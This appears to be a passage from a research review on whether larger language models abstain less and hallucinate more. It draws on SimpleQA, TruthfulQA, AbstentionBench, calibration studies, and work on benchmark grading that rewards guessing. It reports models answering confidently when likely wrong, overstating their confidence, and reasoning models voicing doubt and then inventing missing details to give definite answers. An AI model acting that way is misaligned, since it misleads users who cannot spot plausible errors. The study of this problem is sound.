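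In a follow-up document, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested four newer models: OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the 405B version of Llama 3.1. They drew questions from the hardest 1% of each task to see whether the models would abstain. The o1 models often reasoned for between 50 and 140 seconds and then gave a wrong answer. The models also still got some easy questions wrong. For example, o1-preview unscrambled "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". The researchers describe these examples as anecdotal. The examples show that the newer models sometimes answered when they should have abstained, but without rates, they cannot show whether the larger models did this more often.

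Pablo Haya Coll, a computational linguist in Madrid, tried o1-preview on example prompts from the *Nature* paper and reports a significant improvement on problems that GPT-4 had failed (Science Media Centre Spain, *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI*, 2024). This is evidence of greater ability, but the model may still guess at problems it can't solve. Andreas Kaltenbrunner, another expert quoted in the same piece, objects that sums, anagrams and geographical puzzles are particularly hard for language models and that few people use the models for these tasks. The trend is less regular in more recent model families. Jung and Gonen found that abstention in Qwen 3 generally improved with size up to 14B.

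### Why a larger model might find fewer questions unanswerable

Three years before the *Nature* study, Lin, Hilton and Evans found in *TruthfulQA* (2021) that the largest models in several families were generally the least truthful. They wrote 817 questions that some people answer falsely because of a misconception. A response counted as truthful if it avoided false statements, so "I don't know" and true but irrelevant statements qualified. In GPT-Neo/J, an open family modelled on GPT-3, the largest model was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller.

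One of the questions was what happens if you smash a mirror. The 350-million-parameter GPT-3 answered "You smash a mirror", which is true but uninformative. The 6.7B model answered that the mirror would shatter into a million pieces, and the 175B model answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

The example suggests how growth could reduce abstention. A small language model has learned too little to produce anything resembling an answer to many questions, so it repeats the question or drifts off topic. A larger one has learned what kind of answer each question calls for and which words tend to go together, so it can nearly always supply a date, a name or a familiar saying. If a model abstains mainly when no continuation looks like a good answer, it will abstain less as it grows, even on questions whose answers it has never learned. Its wrong answers will also become more plausible,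 and so harder for people to catch.

*Bigger, Not Necessarily Better*, in Communications of the ACM, describes an experiment by James Michaelov and Benjamin Bergen that shows how learned associations can mislead a larger model. They tested models on sentences such as "few squirrels gather nuts" and "few squirrels gather nails". The models had trouble predicting sensible endings after "few", and the larger ones did worse. Michaelov's explanation is that larger models learn the association between squirrels and nuts more thoroughly, not that they lose track of "few".

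The *TruthfulQA* results only partly fit this account. In a multiple-choice version, Lin and colleagues compared the probabilities a model assigned to true and false answers, so the models could not abstain. The larger models still did worse, and the 6B GPT-Neo/J model was 12% less truthful than the 125-million-parameter one. So at least part of the decline came from larger models learning popular misconceptions more thoroughly, rather than from abstaining less. When the researchers changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia or common sense, truthfulness rose with size in every family.

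### SimpleQA results by size

SimpleQA's questions test knowledge of obscure facts rather than belief in popular misconceptions, and its grading counts abstentions separately. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) reports results on the benchmark's 4,326 questions for three sizes of Anthropic's Claude 3 and two pairs of OpenAI models. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the paper's percentages.

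| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Selective risk | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku (smallest) | 5.1% | 19.6% | 75.3% | 79% | 21% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.7% | 19.3% | 75.0% | 77% | 20% |
| Claude 3 Opus (largest) | 23.5% | 36.9% | 39.6% | 61% | 48% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.6% | 90.5% | 0.9% | 91% | 99% |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% | 61% | 98% |
| o1-mini | 8.1% | 63.4% | 28.5% | 89% | 69% |
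| o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | 9.2% | 53% | 84% |

Claude 3 fits the view best. Haiku and Sonnet behave almost identically, but Opus's abstention rate is 36 percentage points lower than Haiku's. Correct answers increase by 18 points and wrong answers by 17, so on net nearly half of the lost abstentions became errors. If a correct answer scores +1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention zero, Opus does only slightly better than Haiku, with −13.4 per hundred questions compared with −14.5. A model that always abstained would score zero, which is higher than both.

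The GPT-4o pair does not fit this view. The mini version answers 99% of the questions but gets fewer than one in ten right. The larger version answers the same share and makes far fewer errors. Evidently, a small model can also produce an answer to almost any question. Claude 3 Haiku has only slightly less knowledge than GPT-4o mini but abstains on three-quarters of the same questions, so the ability to produce a plausible answer cannot be the only thing that determines whether a model gives one.

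The way Wei and colleagues collected the questions probably raised the error rates of the OpenAI models. Question writers kept a question only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, was wrong, and abstentions did not count as wrong. This selected for questions that a large model had already answered incorrectly. It should affect the Claude models less, but it could still raise Opus's error rate if large models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes.

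### Size or instruction tuning

Critics can object that the *Nature* study attributes an effect of tuning to size. In the GPT line, the three text-davinci models have the same 175 billion parameters as the largest GPT-3, so parameter count cannot explain differences among them. Tuned BLOOM and LLaMA 2 models also avoid far fewer questions than raw versions of the same size. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) likewise attributes the lower avoidance and more plausible errors to instruction-adapted models and does not mention size.

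The rise in errors among raw models is harder to explain by tuning, since they had none. But the plot against compute combines several model families, which differ in more than size. BLOOM models were trained on about 350 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of one), while LLaMA 2 models were trained on 2 trillion. The six raw BLOOM models differ much less from each other, with between 350 and 366 billion training tokens each, and Zhou and colleagues report that their observations hold within this family too. Size therefore probably matters in raw models. However, few people use raw models directly, and among tuned models Zhou and colleagues found only that errors did not decline.

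Developers' aims could also produce both trends, even if size has no direct effect on caution. Zhou and colleagues suggest this themselves, noting that human feedback has usually penalized answers that hedge or sound uncertain, and that one developer set out to build a model that was "never evasive". They therefore think the trend is reversible and propose training models toward the right level of avoidance instead of none.

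### Avoidance that was not abstention

The raw models' avoidant responses were mostly accidental text that did not answer the question, so much of the avoidance that disappeared was never an admission of ignorance. For example, a raw model that responds to a sum with a list of further sums is not abstaining because the sum is too hard. It may not even process the text as a question, because it was not trained to follow instructions.

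When a tuned model answers where a raw one produced stray text, avoidance falls, but the tuned model may have become less cautious or may only have learned to respond in the expected form. The criterion from signal detection theory cannot be used to separate these explanations, because it assumes that every avoidant response results from weighing evidence against a cut-off. Zhou and colleagues did find that the tuned models moved somewhat from stray text toward explicit admissions of ignorance. They call this a positive trend, but add that it was inconsistent and too small to offset the overall fall in avoidance.

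If the raw models avoided easy and hard questions about equally often, their avoidance carried little information about which questions they could answer, so they lost little self-knowledge when tuning removed that avoidance. Zhou and colleagues instead read the flat relationship between avoidance and difficulty as a failure to abstain where abstention was most needed.

This objection does not affect the practical part of the argument. A user who asks for the name of a city and receives irrelevant text knows that the model has failed, but a plausible wrong name gives no such warning. However, the study cannot establish from these responses that larger models have a lower threshold for answering, because many of the smaller models' non-answers may not have involved a threshold.

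### A higher hallucination rate without overconfidence

Even if every avoidant response were a real abstention, a rising hallucination rate would not show that larger models are more reckless. In the earlier bell-curve example, the rate more than triples through greater knowledge alone. The rate is also misleading for the o1 models on SimpleQA. It rises from 69% for o1-mini to 84% for o1-preview, even though wrong answers fall from 63% to 48% of all questions, because abstentions fall even faster, from 28.5% to 9.2%. The results for the tuned models in the *Nature* study could be read the same way, since their correct answers increased with compute while their wrong answers stayed at least as common.

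Claude 3 is harder to explain because Opus gives nearly twice as many wrong answers as Haiku, but the bell-curve model can still account for this without a lower threshold for Opus. If both models separate their right answers from their wrong ones equally well, with a d′ of 1.5, then to match the SimpleQA counts Haiku would have to give every answer with at least a 7% chance of being right, and Opus every answer with at least a 10% chance. Opus would therefore have a slightly higher threshold than Haiku. It would still make more errors because many more of its answers would be above the threshold, since it would get 25% of the questions right if it had to answer them all, compared with 7% for Haiku.

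The conclusion depends on the two models having the same d′. If Haiku's is 1.5 but Opus's is 2, the same counts put Opus's cut-off at about 4%, below Haiku's. Opus would then be willing to answer with a lower chance of being right than Haiku, either because it is more overconfident or because it has a lower threshold. So an advocate of this view could accept that larger models are better at telling what they know and still argue that they guess too readily. Under either assumption, both models answer many questions they are very likely to get wrong.

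Wei and colleagues published confidence measurements for the OpenAI pairs but not for Claude 3. They asked each model to state its confidence as a percentage, and asked each question 100 times to see how often the model repeated its most common answer. By both measures, GPT-4o was better calibrated than GPT-4o-mini, and o1-preview better than o1-mini. All four models overstated their confidence when asked for a percentage, but the larger model in each pair did so less.

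## The view that larger models know their limits better

The opposing view holds that a larger model is better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, and so better at deciding when to abstain. The better calibration of the larger OpenAI models fits this view. If the view is correct, a large model would make fewer errors than a small one from the same family when both answer the same share of questions, partly because it knows more and partly because it chooses better which questions to skip.

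### Asking a model to judge its own answers

The classic evidence for this view comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), which tested four Anthropic models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. All four were raw language models trained on 850 billion tokens, so they differed in little besides size.

On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, calibration improved with size in almost every case. The researchers included TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions on which Lin and colleagues had found larger models less truthful. When the prompt listed the answer options, the larger models no longer did worse.

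For open questions, the researchers had the model answer, then showed it the question and its answer and asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. They called the probability that the model assigned to "true" P(True). Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Adding examples helped, mainly by improving calibration rather than the ranking of right answers above wrong ones. On short-answer tasks, showing the model five of its own attempts before asking about one of them also helped. For example, a model judging "James Monroe" as the third US president might see that it had also answered "Thomas Jefferson" twice.

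Self-evaluation improved with model size on nearly every task. Answers with a P(True) above 50% were more accurate than the model's answers overall, and this gap widened with size. This improvement occurred even though larger models' answers were harder to judge. Models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from smaller models.

The model estimates P(IK), the probability that "I know", before it answers, so this measure is closer to a decision to abstain. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained the model to predict the share that were right. The 52B model gave a P(IK) of 18% when asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dated from 2013. P(IK) rose to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame.

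P(IK) generalised only partly to other tasks. After being trained on trivia alone, the 52B model had an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions and 0.93 on arithmetic, but 0.69 on writing Python functions, 0.62 on mathematical word problems and 0.61 on Lambada, a story-completion task. On unfamiliar tasks, AUROC generally rose with size, but calibration was often poor, usually because the models were underconfident. On Lambada, P(IK) was low for every question, so a cut-off chosen on trivia would have made the model skip many questions it could answer. When the researchers trained the model on all the tasks except the word problems, its AUROC rose to 0.85 on Lambada and 0.75 on the word problems.

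A high P(IK) might also mean only that a question is easy for any model. To check this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12B models trained on different text, using questions that only one of them answered correctly. Each model's average P(IK) was about six percentage points higher on the questions only it got right. P(IK) therefore contains some information about the particular model, though not much.

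Later work supports the P(True) result more clearly than the calibration result. In *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs*, Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models from the InternVL and Qwen-VL series, which answer questions about images. The average AUROC of P(True) was 0.66 for the 2B models and 0.75 for the largest models, those with at least 26B parameters. But *Walking Through Uncertainty* (2026), which compared the 3B and 7B versions of the audio model Qwen2.5-Omni, found that neither was consistently better calibrated. Kadavath and colleagues had warned that tuning could disturb calibration. Versions of their models trained on human feedback looked badly miscalibrated, although a single adjustment that flattened their probabilities largely fixed this.

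### Comparing models at equal coverage

Better self-evaluation should reduce errors among the answers a model gives, but models that answer different shares of the questions are hard to compare. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one model answers 5% of the questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first model gives wrong answers to only 0.05% of all the questions, compared with 8% for the second, but it gives far fewer correct ones. These error rates don't show which model is better at choosing what to answer, because the second might also get 99% right if it answered only its most confident 5%. The fair test is to raise the second model's confidence cut-off until both models have the same coverage, then compare their selective risk.

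Zhang and colleagues used this test to compare two ways of making a model abstain. In abstention training, the model learns when to say that it does not know. The alternative is to leave the model as it is and withhold any answer whose confidence is below a threshold. They write the selective risk r at coverage c as

r(c) = r₀/c − G_ans − [(1 − c)/c] · G_dis

Here r₀ is the original model's error rate when it answers every question. G_ans is the net number of answers that training corrected, divided by the number of questions answered. G_dis is the share of skipped questions that the original model would have got wrong.

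The researchers applied this formula to TruthRL, a method that rewards correct answers, penalizes wrong ones, and scores abstentions in between. They used three models and three sets of factual questions. On average, 84% of the questions that TruthRL skipped were ones the original model would have got wrong. The figure was 59% for a threshold on the answer's average log-probability and 85% for a threshold on semantic entropy, which measures how much several sampled answers differ in meaning. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from answering more questions correctly, not from choosing better which questions to skip.

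All three models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the experiment provides no evidence about the effect of size. It does show that one model can make fewer errors than another at equal coverage solely because its answers are better. The same may be true when a larger model outperforms a smaller one.

### Error and coverage in the Qwen 2.5 family

*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) reports selective-prediction results for the 1.5B and 7B versions of Qwen 2.5. Both models answered multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA and ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions. Phalod then ranked the answers by self-verification, a form of P(True).

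| Test and model | Accuracy if it answers everything | Error at 80% coverage | Error at 50% coverage | Coverage at 20% error | Coverage at 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge, 1.5B | 49.2% | 43.1% | 32.1% | 26.2% | 9.6% |
| ARC-Challenge, 7B | 60.2% | 27.1% | 12.1% | 66.6% | 46.3% |
| TruthfulQA, 1.5B | 43.9% | 54.5% | 52.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TruthfulQA, 7B | 52.9% | 39.5% | 35.1% | 0.9% | 0.3% |

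The ARC-Challenge results strongly support the view. When each model answers the half of the questions it is most confident about, the 7B model gets 12% of them wrong and the 1.5B model gets 32% wrong. If the user can accept one error in ten answers, the larger model can answer nearly five times as many questions as the smaller one.

On TruthfulQA, the larger model again makes fewer errors at equal coverage, but neither model can answer even 1% of the questions while keeping its error rate to 20%. Phalod suggests that a self-check may catch a slip in reasoning more easily than a fluent falsehood. When confidence is measured instead by the total log-probability of the chosen option, the 7B model can answer 35% of the questions at 20% error, while the 1.5B model can answer only 1%.

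Size does not guarantee a useful self-check in other families. Phalod also tested an 8B Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its reasoning model R1. On ARC-Challenge, this 8B model's self-verification ranked its answers slightly worse than chance.

The advantage continues at larger sizes in *Safety-Flag* (2026), a test of models as content moderators. Qwen 2.5 7B made errors on 20.5% of all items and on 8.4% of the half it was most confident about, compared with 13.6% and 4.4% for the 32B model.

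### How much of the gain comes from ranking

Phalod's results make it possible to roughly separate the effects of knowledge and ranking, because one confidence measure did not improve with model size. That measure, the average log-probability of the chosen option, had an AUROC of 0.56 on ARC-Challenge for both models. When answers were ranked by it, the larger model's error rate at 50% coverage was 10 percentage points lower than the smaller model's, close to the 11-point gain in accuracy. When the same answers were ranked by self-verification, the difference was 20 points. So about half of the improvement came from knowing more and half from better ranking.

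Comparing each model with a perfect ranking of its own answers also separates the two. As Seifi and colleagues explain, a model with accuracy a and a permitted error rate r could then reach a coverage of

a / (1 − r)

A model that could perfectly separate the questions it gets right from those it gets wrong would answer all the first kind, then add wrong answers until they made up a share r of its answers. This sets a ceiling on the share of questions it can answer at that error rate. On ARC-Challenge at 20% error, the ceiling is 62% for the 1.5B model and 75% for the 7B model. The 7B model's ceiling is higher because it can answer more questions correctly, but it also came much closer to its ceiling, reaching 89% of it compared with 43% for the 1.5B model.

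Ranking seems to matter less in *Safety-Flag*. Under the equal-width bell-curve model, the published error rates imply a d′ of about 1.0 for the 7B model and 1.1 for the 32B model. If d′ had stayed the same, the gain in accuracy would have cut the error rate at 50% coverage from 8.4% to about 5.1%. The small improvement in ranking would account for the remaining drop to 4.4%.

Zhang and colleagues' G_dis is less suitable for comparing sizes, because it cleanly separates skill at answering from skill at choosing what to skip only when both methods start from the same model. On ARC-Challenge at 50% coverage, the 1.5B model would have got 70% of its skipped questions wrong and the 7B model 68%. The 7B model had fewer wrong answers to skip, so these similar figures don't mean the two models were equally good at choosing what to skip.

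A similar problem affects the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC), which averages selective risk over all levels of coverage. It falls when a model becomes more accurate, even if its ranking stays the same. In *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) found that ranking answers by confidence reduced AURC by 17% for Qwen 3 1.7B, 24% for 4B and 26% for 8B, compared with no selection. Yet the 8B model had the lowest AUROC of the three. Its AURC fell more because it had more correct answers to rank at the top. *Chinese Decision* (Yan and Guo, 2026) separates ranking from accuracy by using excess AURC, which subtracts the area that a perfect ranking would leave.

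*Bigger or Cheaper?* (Ferdous, 2026) compared the 2B and 7B Qwen2-VL image models on photographs of food, including versions spoiled by blur, glare or poor light. The table lists these results alongside those of Seifi and Asaria.

| Study | Models, smallest to largest | Confidence measure | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asaria and colleagues | Llama 3: 1B, 3B, 8B | Average log-probability of the answer | 0.78, 0.82, 0.86 |
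| Asaria and colleagues | Qwen 3: 1.7B, 4B, 8B | Average log-probability of the answer | 0.76, 0.78, 0.73 |
| Seifi and colleagues | InternVL and Qwen-VL: 2B, 7–8B, 26–72B | P(True) | 0.66, 0.71, 0.75 |
| Seifi and colleagues | InternVL and Qwen-VL: 2B, 7–8B, 26–72B | Disagreement among ten sampled answers | 0.73–0.75 at every size |
| Ferdous | Qwen2-VL: 2B, 7B | Average probability of the answer's tokens | 0.80, 0.98 |
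| Ferdous | Qwen2-VL: 2B, 7B | Percentage the model states | 0.61, 0.69 |

Whether ranking improves with size depends on the confidence measure and the model family. In the models Seifi and colleagues tested, P(True) ranks better as size increases, while disagreement among samples is about equally informative at every size. (The Llama series mixes releases, since the 8B model is from Llama 3.1 and the smaller two are from Llama 3.2.) In another series, from 1.5B to 72B, *One Axis, No Brake* (2026) found that AUROC was near chance for the smallest model and rose with size only up to 7B.

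The rise in AUROC from 0.80 to 0.98 that Ferdous reports probably overstates the effect of size. Both figures come from models compressed to 4-bit precision, which saves memory by storing each parameter less exactly. Compression had damaged the 2B model's signal, which had an AUROC of 0.95 at normal precision. Ferdous did not test an uncompressed 7B model, so the effect of size alone remains uncertain.

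Still, the comparison shows that a better signal can help a model abstain when the evidence is poor. Ferdous set a cut-off for each compressed model so that it answered 90% of the clear photographs, then used the same cut-off for the spoiled ones. In the strongest glare, the 2B model answered 65% of the questions and got 18% of those wrong, while the 7B model answered only 44% and made no errors.

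Some apparent differences by size are based on very few errors. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), AUROC rose from 0.64 for GPT-5-nano to 0.92 for GPT-5, but fell from 0.87 for GPT-4.1-nano to 0.79 for GPT-4.1-mini. The test had 108 questions, and three of these four models got six or fewer wrong.

Even a real gain in AUROC can come from greater knowledge rather than a better sense of its limits. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) points out that a newer model may score higher because it expresses more doubt about the errors it still makes, or because it no longer makes the confident errors that lowered its predecessor's score. Successive versions of Claude Opus showed signs of expressing more doubt about their remaining errors. The same two explanations apply when a larger model has a higher AUROC than a smaller one.

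Greater accuracy can also come with worse ranking. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) compared ordinary and reasoning models of the same architecture and size, and found that the reasoning models were more accurate but had lower AUROC.

In Seifi and colleagues' data, coverage at 20% error ranged from 20% to 61% across models, mostly because their accuracy differed. Average AUROC ranged only from 0.67 to 0.75. Whether an improvement comes from accuracy or AUROC matters for the claim that larger models know their limits better, though it may not matter much for the practical claim that they make fewer errors at equal coverage.

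### A signal that the model may not use

In all these selective-prediction tests, a researcher ranks the answers and withholds the least confident ones. A chatbot has to decide for itself whether to answer, and it may make poor use of a signal that a researcher can measure, or have no access to it. *Grad Detect* (2026) describes a detector that predicts whether an answer is correct from gradients, the directions in which training would adjust the model's parameters. The detector's accuracy rises with model size in every family tested, but a model has no access to its own gradients as it answers.

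Kadavath and colleagues found an early case of this gap. When they replaced the last option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration fell sharply. Even the 52B model chose the new option too rarely, with or without examples of its use. In Jung and Gonen's tests, the 32B Qwen 3 model similarly answered questions about names it could identify as invented.

Yang and colleagues ran the clearest test by size, asking Qwen 3 models to choose between attempting a problem and handing it to a stronger system. They scored the choices with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a model identifies the problems it can solve and the ones it cannot. A model that could solve 82% of the problems and attempted all of them would score only 0.45. Before any special training, scores did not improve as the models grew. On mathematics, they were 0.53 at 1.7B, 0.51 at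 4B, 0.49 at 8B and 0.51 at 14B, and on science questions they ranged from 0.42 to 0.46.

A lack of information does not fully explain the problem. On mathematics, a probe (a small separate classifier) reached a macro-F1 of 0.70 for the 1.7B model and 0.71 for the 4B model without changing either model's ability to solve problems. Reinforcement learning on the choice between answering and abstaining raised the models' own scores to between 0.75 and 0.80. The scores after training did not rise with size either, though macro-F1 may be a harder test for larger models because they have fewer failures to identify.

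Evidence also suggests that models act sensibly on their estimates of their own ability. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to predict their success and then decide whether to take on tasks where failure carried a penalty. The models' decisions were approximately rational given their estimates, but still poor because the estimates were too optimistic. Newer and larger models were generally no better at distinguishing tasks they would succeed at from tasks they would fail, except among Claude models.

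Seifi and colleagues report that larger and newer image models abstain more reliably when a prompt tells them to reply "UNKNOWN" if unsure. This is direct evidence for the view, because the models themselves choose whether to answer. However, the study's score also credits every correct answer a model gives, so a more accurate model would score higher even if it never abstained.

Training can make a model's decision to abstain follow its confidence more closely. Asaria and colleagues fine-tuned models to say "I'm not sure" on questions where their original confidence was low. The resulting Llama 1B model answered 19% of new questions and got 39% of those wrong, while the 8B model answered 38% and got 16% of those wrong. The 8B model's advantage is clear even though the two models answered different shares of the questions, because it answered more and was wrong less often. Across the test,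 though, models answered 36% of all items wrongly and with too much confidence for this method to catch.

Better use of confidence on one set of questions may not carry over to another. Terven and colleagues filtered the answers of Qwen 3 14B on TriviaQA using calibrated P(True). The filter released answers to 20% of the questions, and 23% of those answers were wrong. A selector trained on the same 14B model's right and wrong answers released 31%, and 14.5% of those were wrong. On NQ-Open, another set of factual questions, the selector again did better than the filter. But with the same penalties for errors, always abstaining would have scored higher than either.

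## The view that training and scoring set the threshold

A third view holds that size matters little, and that a model's threshold for answering depends on what its developer rewarded in training and which benchmarks the developer wanted it to do well on. Kalai and colleagues state this view most fully, first in an OpenAI preprint in September 2025 and then in *Nature* in April 2026. They explain separately why a newly pretrained model produces falsehoods and why later training fails to remove them.

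### Why pretraining produces false statements

Kalai and colleagues show that producing a valid statement is harder than judging whether a given statement is valid, because anyone can use a text generator to make that judgment. The generator assigns a probability to every possible response, so we can classify a response as valid if its probability is above some cut-off and as an error otherwise. If nobody could tell valid responses from errors, this method would also misclassify some responses, which means the generator would give some errors a probability above the cut-off or some valid responses a probability at or below it.

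To make this precise, let V be the set of valid responses and E the set of plausible errors. The judge's test is an even mix of valid responses and randomly chosen errors, and the cut-off is 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Then

generator's error rate ≥ 2 × (judge's error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

The factor of 2 comes from comparing how often an error appears in the judge's test and in the generator's output. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test. The judge misclassifies it as valid only if the generator produces it with a probability above 1/|E|, which is at least twice as often. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability that the generator gives to responses above the cut-off and how often those responses occur in the training text. Pretraining should keep δ small, because if the two differed, rescaling the probabilities would improve the model's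 predictions.

Suppose a model has never seen a certain person's birthday and gives each of the 365 possible dates the same probability. That probability, 1/365, is just below the cut-off of 1/364, so the judge classifies every date as an error. It is wrong only about the true date, which makes up half of its test, so its error rate is 50%. From this, the formula gives a minimum error rate of 99.7% for the model, which is actually wrong 364 times in 365.

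The same reasoning gives a rule for arbitrary facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This is because the share of facts that appear once is a good estimate of how often a new question will concern a fact that never appeared, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. Country capitals appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

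This rule applies to any learning method, so it also holds for a larger model trained on the same text. A larger model can still make fewer of the errors that come from being too simple for the task. Kalai and colleagues give the example of the old trigram models, which predicted each word from only the previous two. After "out of", such a model makes the same prediction whether the sentence began with "She" or "He", so it will choose wrongly between "her mind" and "his mind" at least half the time.

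A finished chatbot could still avoid falsehoods, since a model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors. Such a model would have a large δ because its replies would look nothing like the training text, but post-training can change a model in that way. The second half of the argument is about why post-training usually doesn't go far enough.

### Why right-or-wrong grading favours guessing

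Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. With no penalty for errors, the threshold t is zero, so a model of any size scores best by always guessing, however small its chance of being right.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks used on prominent leaderboards and found only one, WildBench, that gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even WildBench may favour guessing, because its scoring guide gives 3 or 4 points out of 10 to a response that does not help the user, which could include "I don't know", and 5 or 6 to a fair response with factual errors. Developers use such scores to choose training data and methods, so they may end up selecting models that guess. The researchers argue that adding a separate hallucination test would do little to offset this while the main scores still penalize abstention.

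They propose stating the scoring rule in each question. For example, if abstaining earns 75% of the credit, the model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. They tested this on SimpleQA with four models from different companies, using a safeguard in which the model answered twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. When the prompt did not mention scoring, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 49% to 36% for Grok 4. A developer who cared about accuracy would have rejected it. When the prompt included the rule, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero. At zero penalty, the researchers used a version that picked the better of the two answers instead of abstaining.

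In all but one case, the models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, so instructions do affect their thresholds. But with penalties of three and nine points per error, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, and would have done better by always abstaining. Kalai and colleagues call this overconfidence, but well-calibrated models could also get these scores if they answered when their confidence was below the stated threshold.

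The researchers acknowledge that users rarely state a penalty in real conversations. Another weakness is that the experiment does not test whether leaderboards influence model behaviour, a claim that rests on an argument about how developers work.

### Two models with similar knowledge

The models o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini had similar accuracy on SimpleQA but abstained on 1% and 52% of questions, respectively. This comparison is better evidence that thresholds can differ when knowledge does not, but on its own it doesn't show how many more questions gpt-5-thinking-mini could have answered. Kalai and colleagues later reran both models, calling the newer one GPT-5-mini, and also tested them with a prompt that gave credit only for correct answers and told them to guess if unsure.

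| Model | Prompt | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | Told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | Question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini | Told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

When both models guess, their accuracy is within two percentage points, so they have about the same knowledge of what SimpleQA tests. Nearly all of the difference in abstention must therefore come from how readily they answer. GPT-5-mini also mostly skipped questions it would have gotten wrong. It was right on 43% of the questions it answered without being told to guess, but on only about 9% of the additional questions it answered when told to.

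The instruction changed GPT-5-mini's abstention rate by more than 60 percentage points without changing its parameters, a larger shift than any difference between model sizes on SimpleQA described so far. The comparison is weak evidence about size because the models come from different releases, but it does complicate the claim about benchmarks. OpenAI released a model that abstains on more than half of these questions when most leaderboards gave no credit for abstaining, so a developer can evidently train for caution anyway.

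### AbstentionBench

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct support for the claim that size matters little. It combines 20 datasets, which together contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones for comparison. Some of the unanswerable questions have no known answer, and others rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion, concern events after the model's training, or leave out essential information, such as how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram when the dog's weight isn't given.

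The main measure is recall, the share of should-abstain questions on which a model abstains. A smaller language model judged the responses and agreed with human labels 88% of the time. The researchers define abstention broadly, so a response with a clear caveat can count even if it also gives a partial answer.

Average recall was 66% for Llama 3.1 8B, 64% for 70B and 68% for 405B. On most datasets, nearly all of the models' abstentions were appropriate, so the 8B model did not match the larger ones simply by refusing everything. This differs from the Llama results on obscure Wikipedia facts, where the 8B model abstained far more than the other two. The likely reason is that the larger models know more of those facts, whereas extra knowledge rarely supplies a detail missing from the question, such as a dog's weight.

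An average over 20 datasets can hide changes in opposite directions. Among all the models tested, the more accurate ones abstained more appropriately on school mathematics problems with missing information, but less appropriately on questions whose answers had changed since training. The finding on scale is also based mainly on one model family.

Training for reasoning had a much larger effect than size. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models from which other developers had made them:

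| Original model | Reasoning version | Accuracy | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | s1.1 32B | 75% → 80% | 71% → 43% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek R1 Distill 70B | 78% → 81% | 66% → 46% |

In both cases, model size stayed the same, accuracy rose slightly and recall fell by 20 points or more. Recall also fell on mathematics and science questions, where reasoning training helps most. The models often expressed uncertainty in their written reasoning and then gave a definite final answer, sometimes after inventing the missing information. Liu, Liu and colleagues likewise found in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* that reasoning models keep failing to abstain on mathematics problems that lack necessary conditions.

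Letting a model reason for longer differs from training it to reason, and its effects vary. When Kirichenko and colleagues let s1.1 reason for longer, its accuracy rose, but its abstention stayed flat on one mathematics dataset and fell on another. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. In *PhantomBench*, more reasoning led gpt-oss-20B to invent fewer dates. A system prompt that described when to abstain raised recall for both ordinary and reasoning models, with little increase in inappropriate abstentions.

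### What reinforcement learning does to refusals

That comparison doesn't show which part of either reasoning model's training caused the loss. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models themselves using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many problems and becomes more likely to give responses that earn a reward. The models were a 1.5B version of Qwen 2.5 specialized in mathematics, two general 7B versions of Qwen 2.5, and Llama 3.1 8B.

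The training set contained about 40,000 competition problems, and every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it did not know the answer. A correct answer earned one point, while a wrong answer and a refusal both earned nothing. Kalai and colleagues criticize the same right-or-wrong grading in benchmarks.

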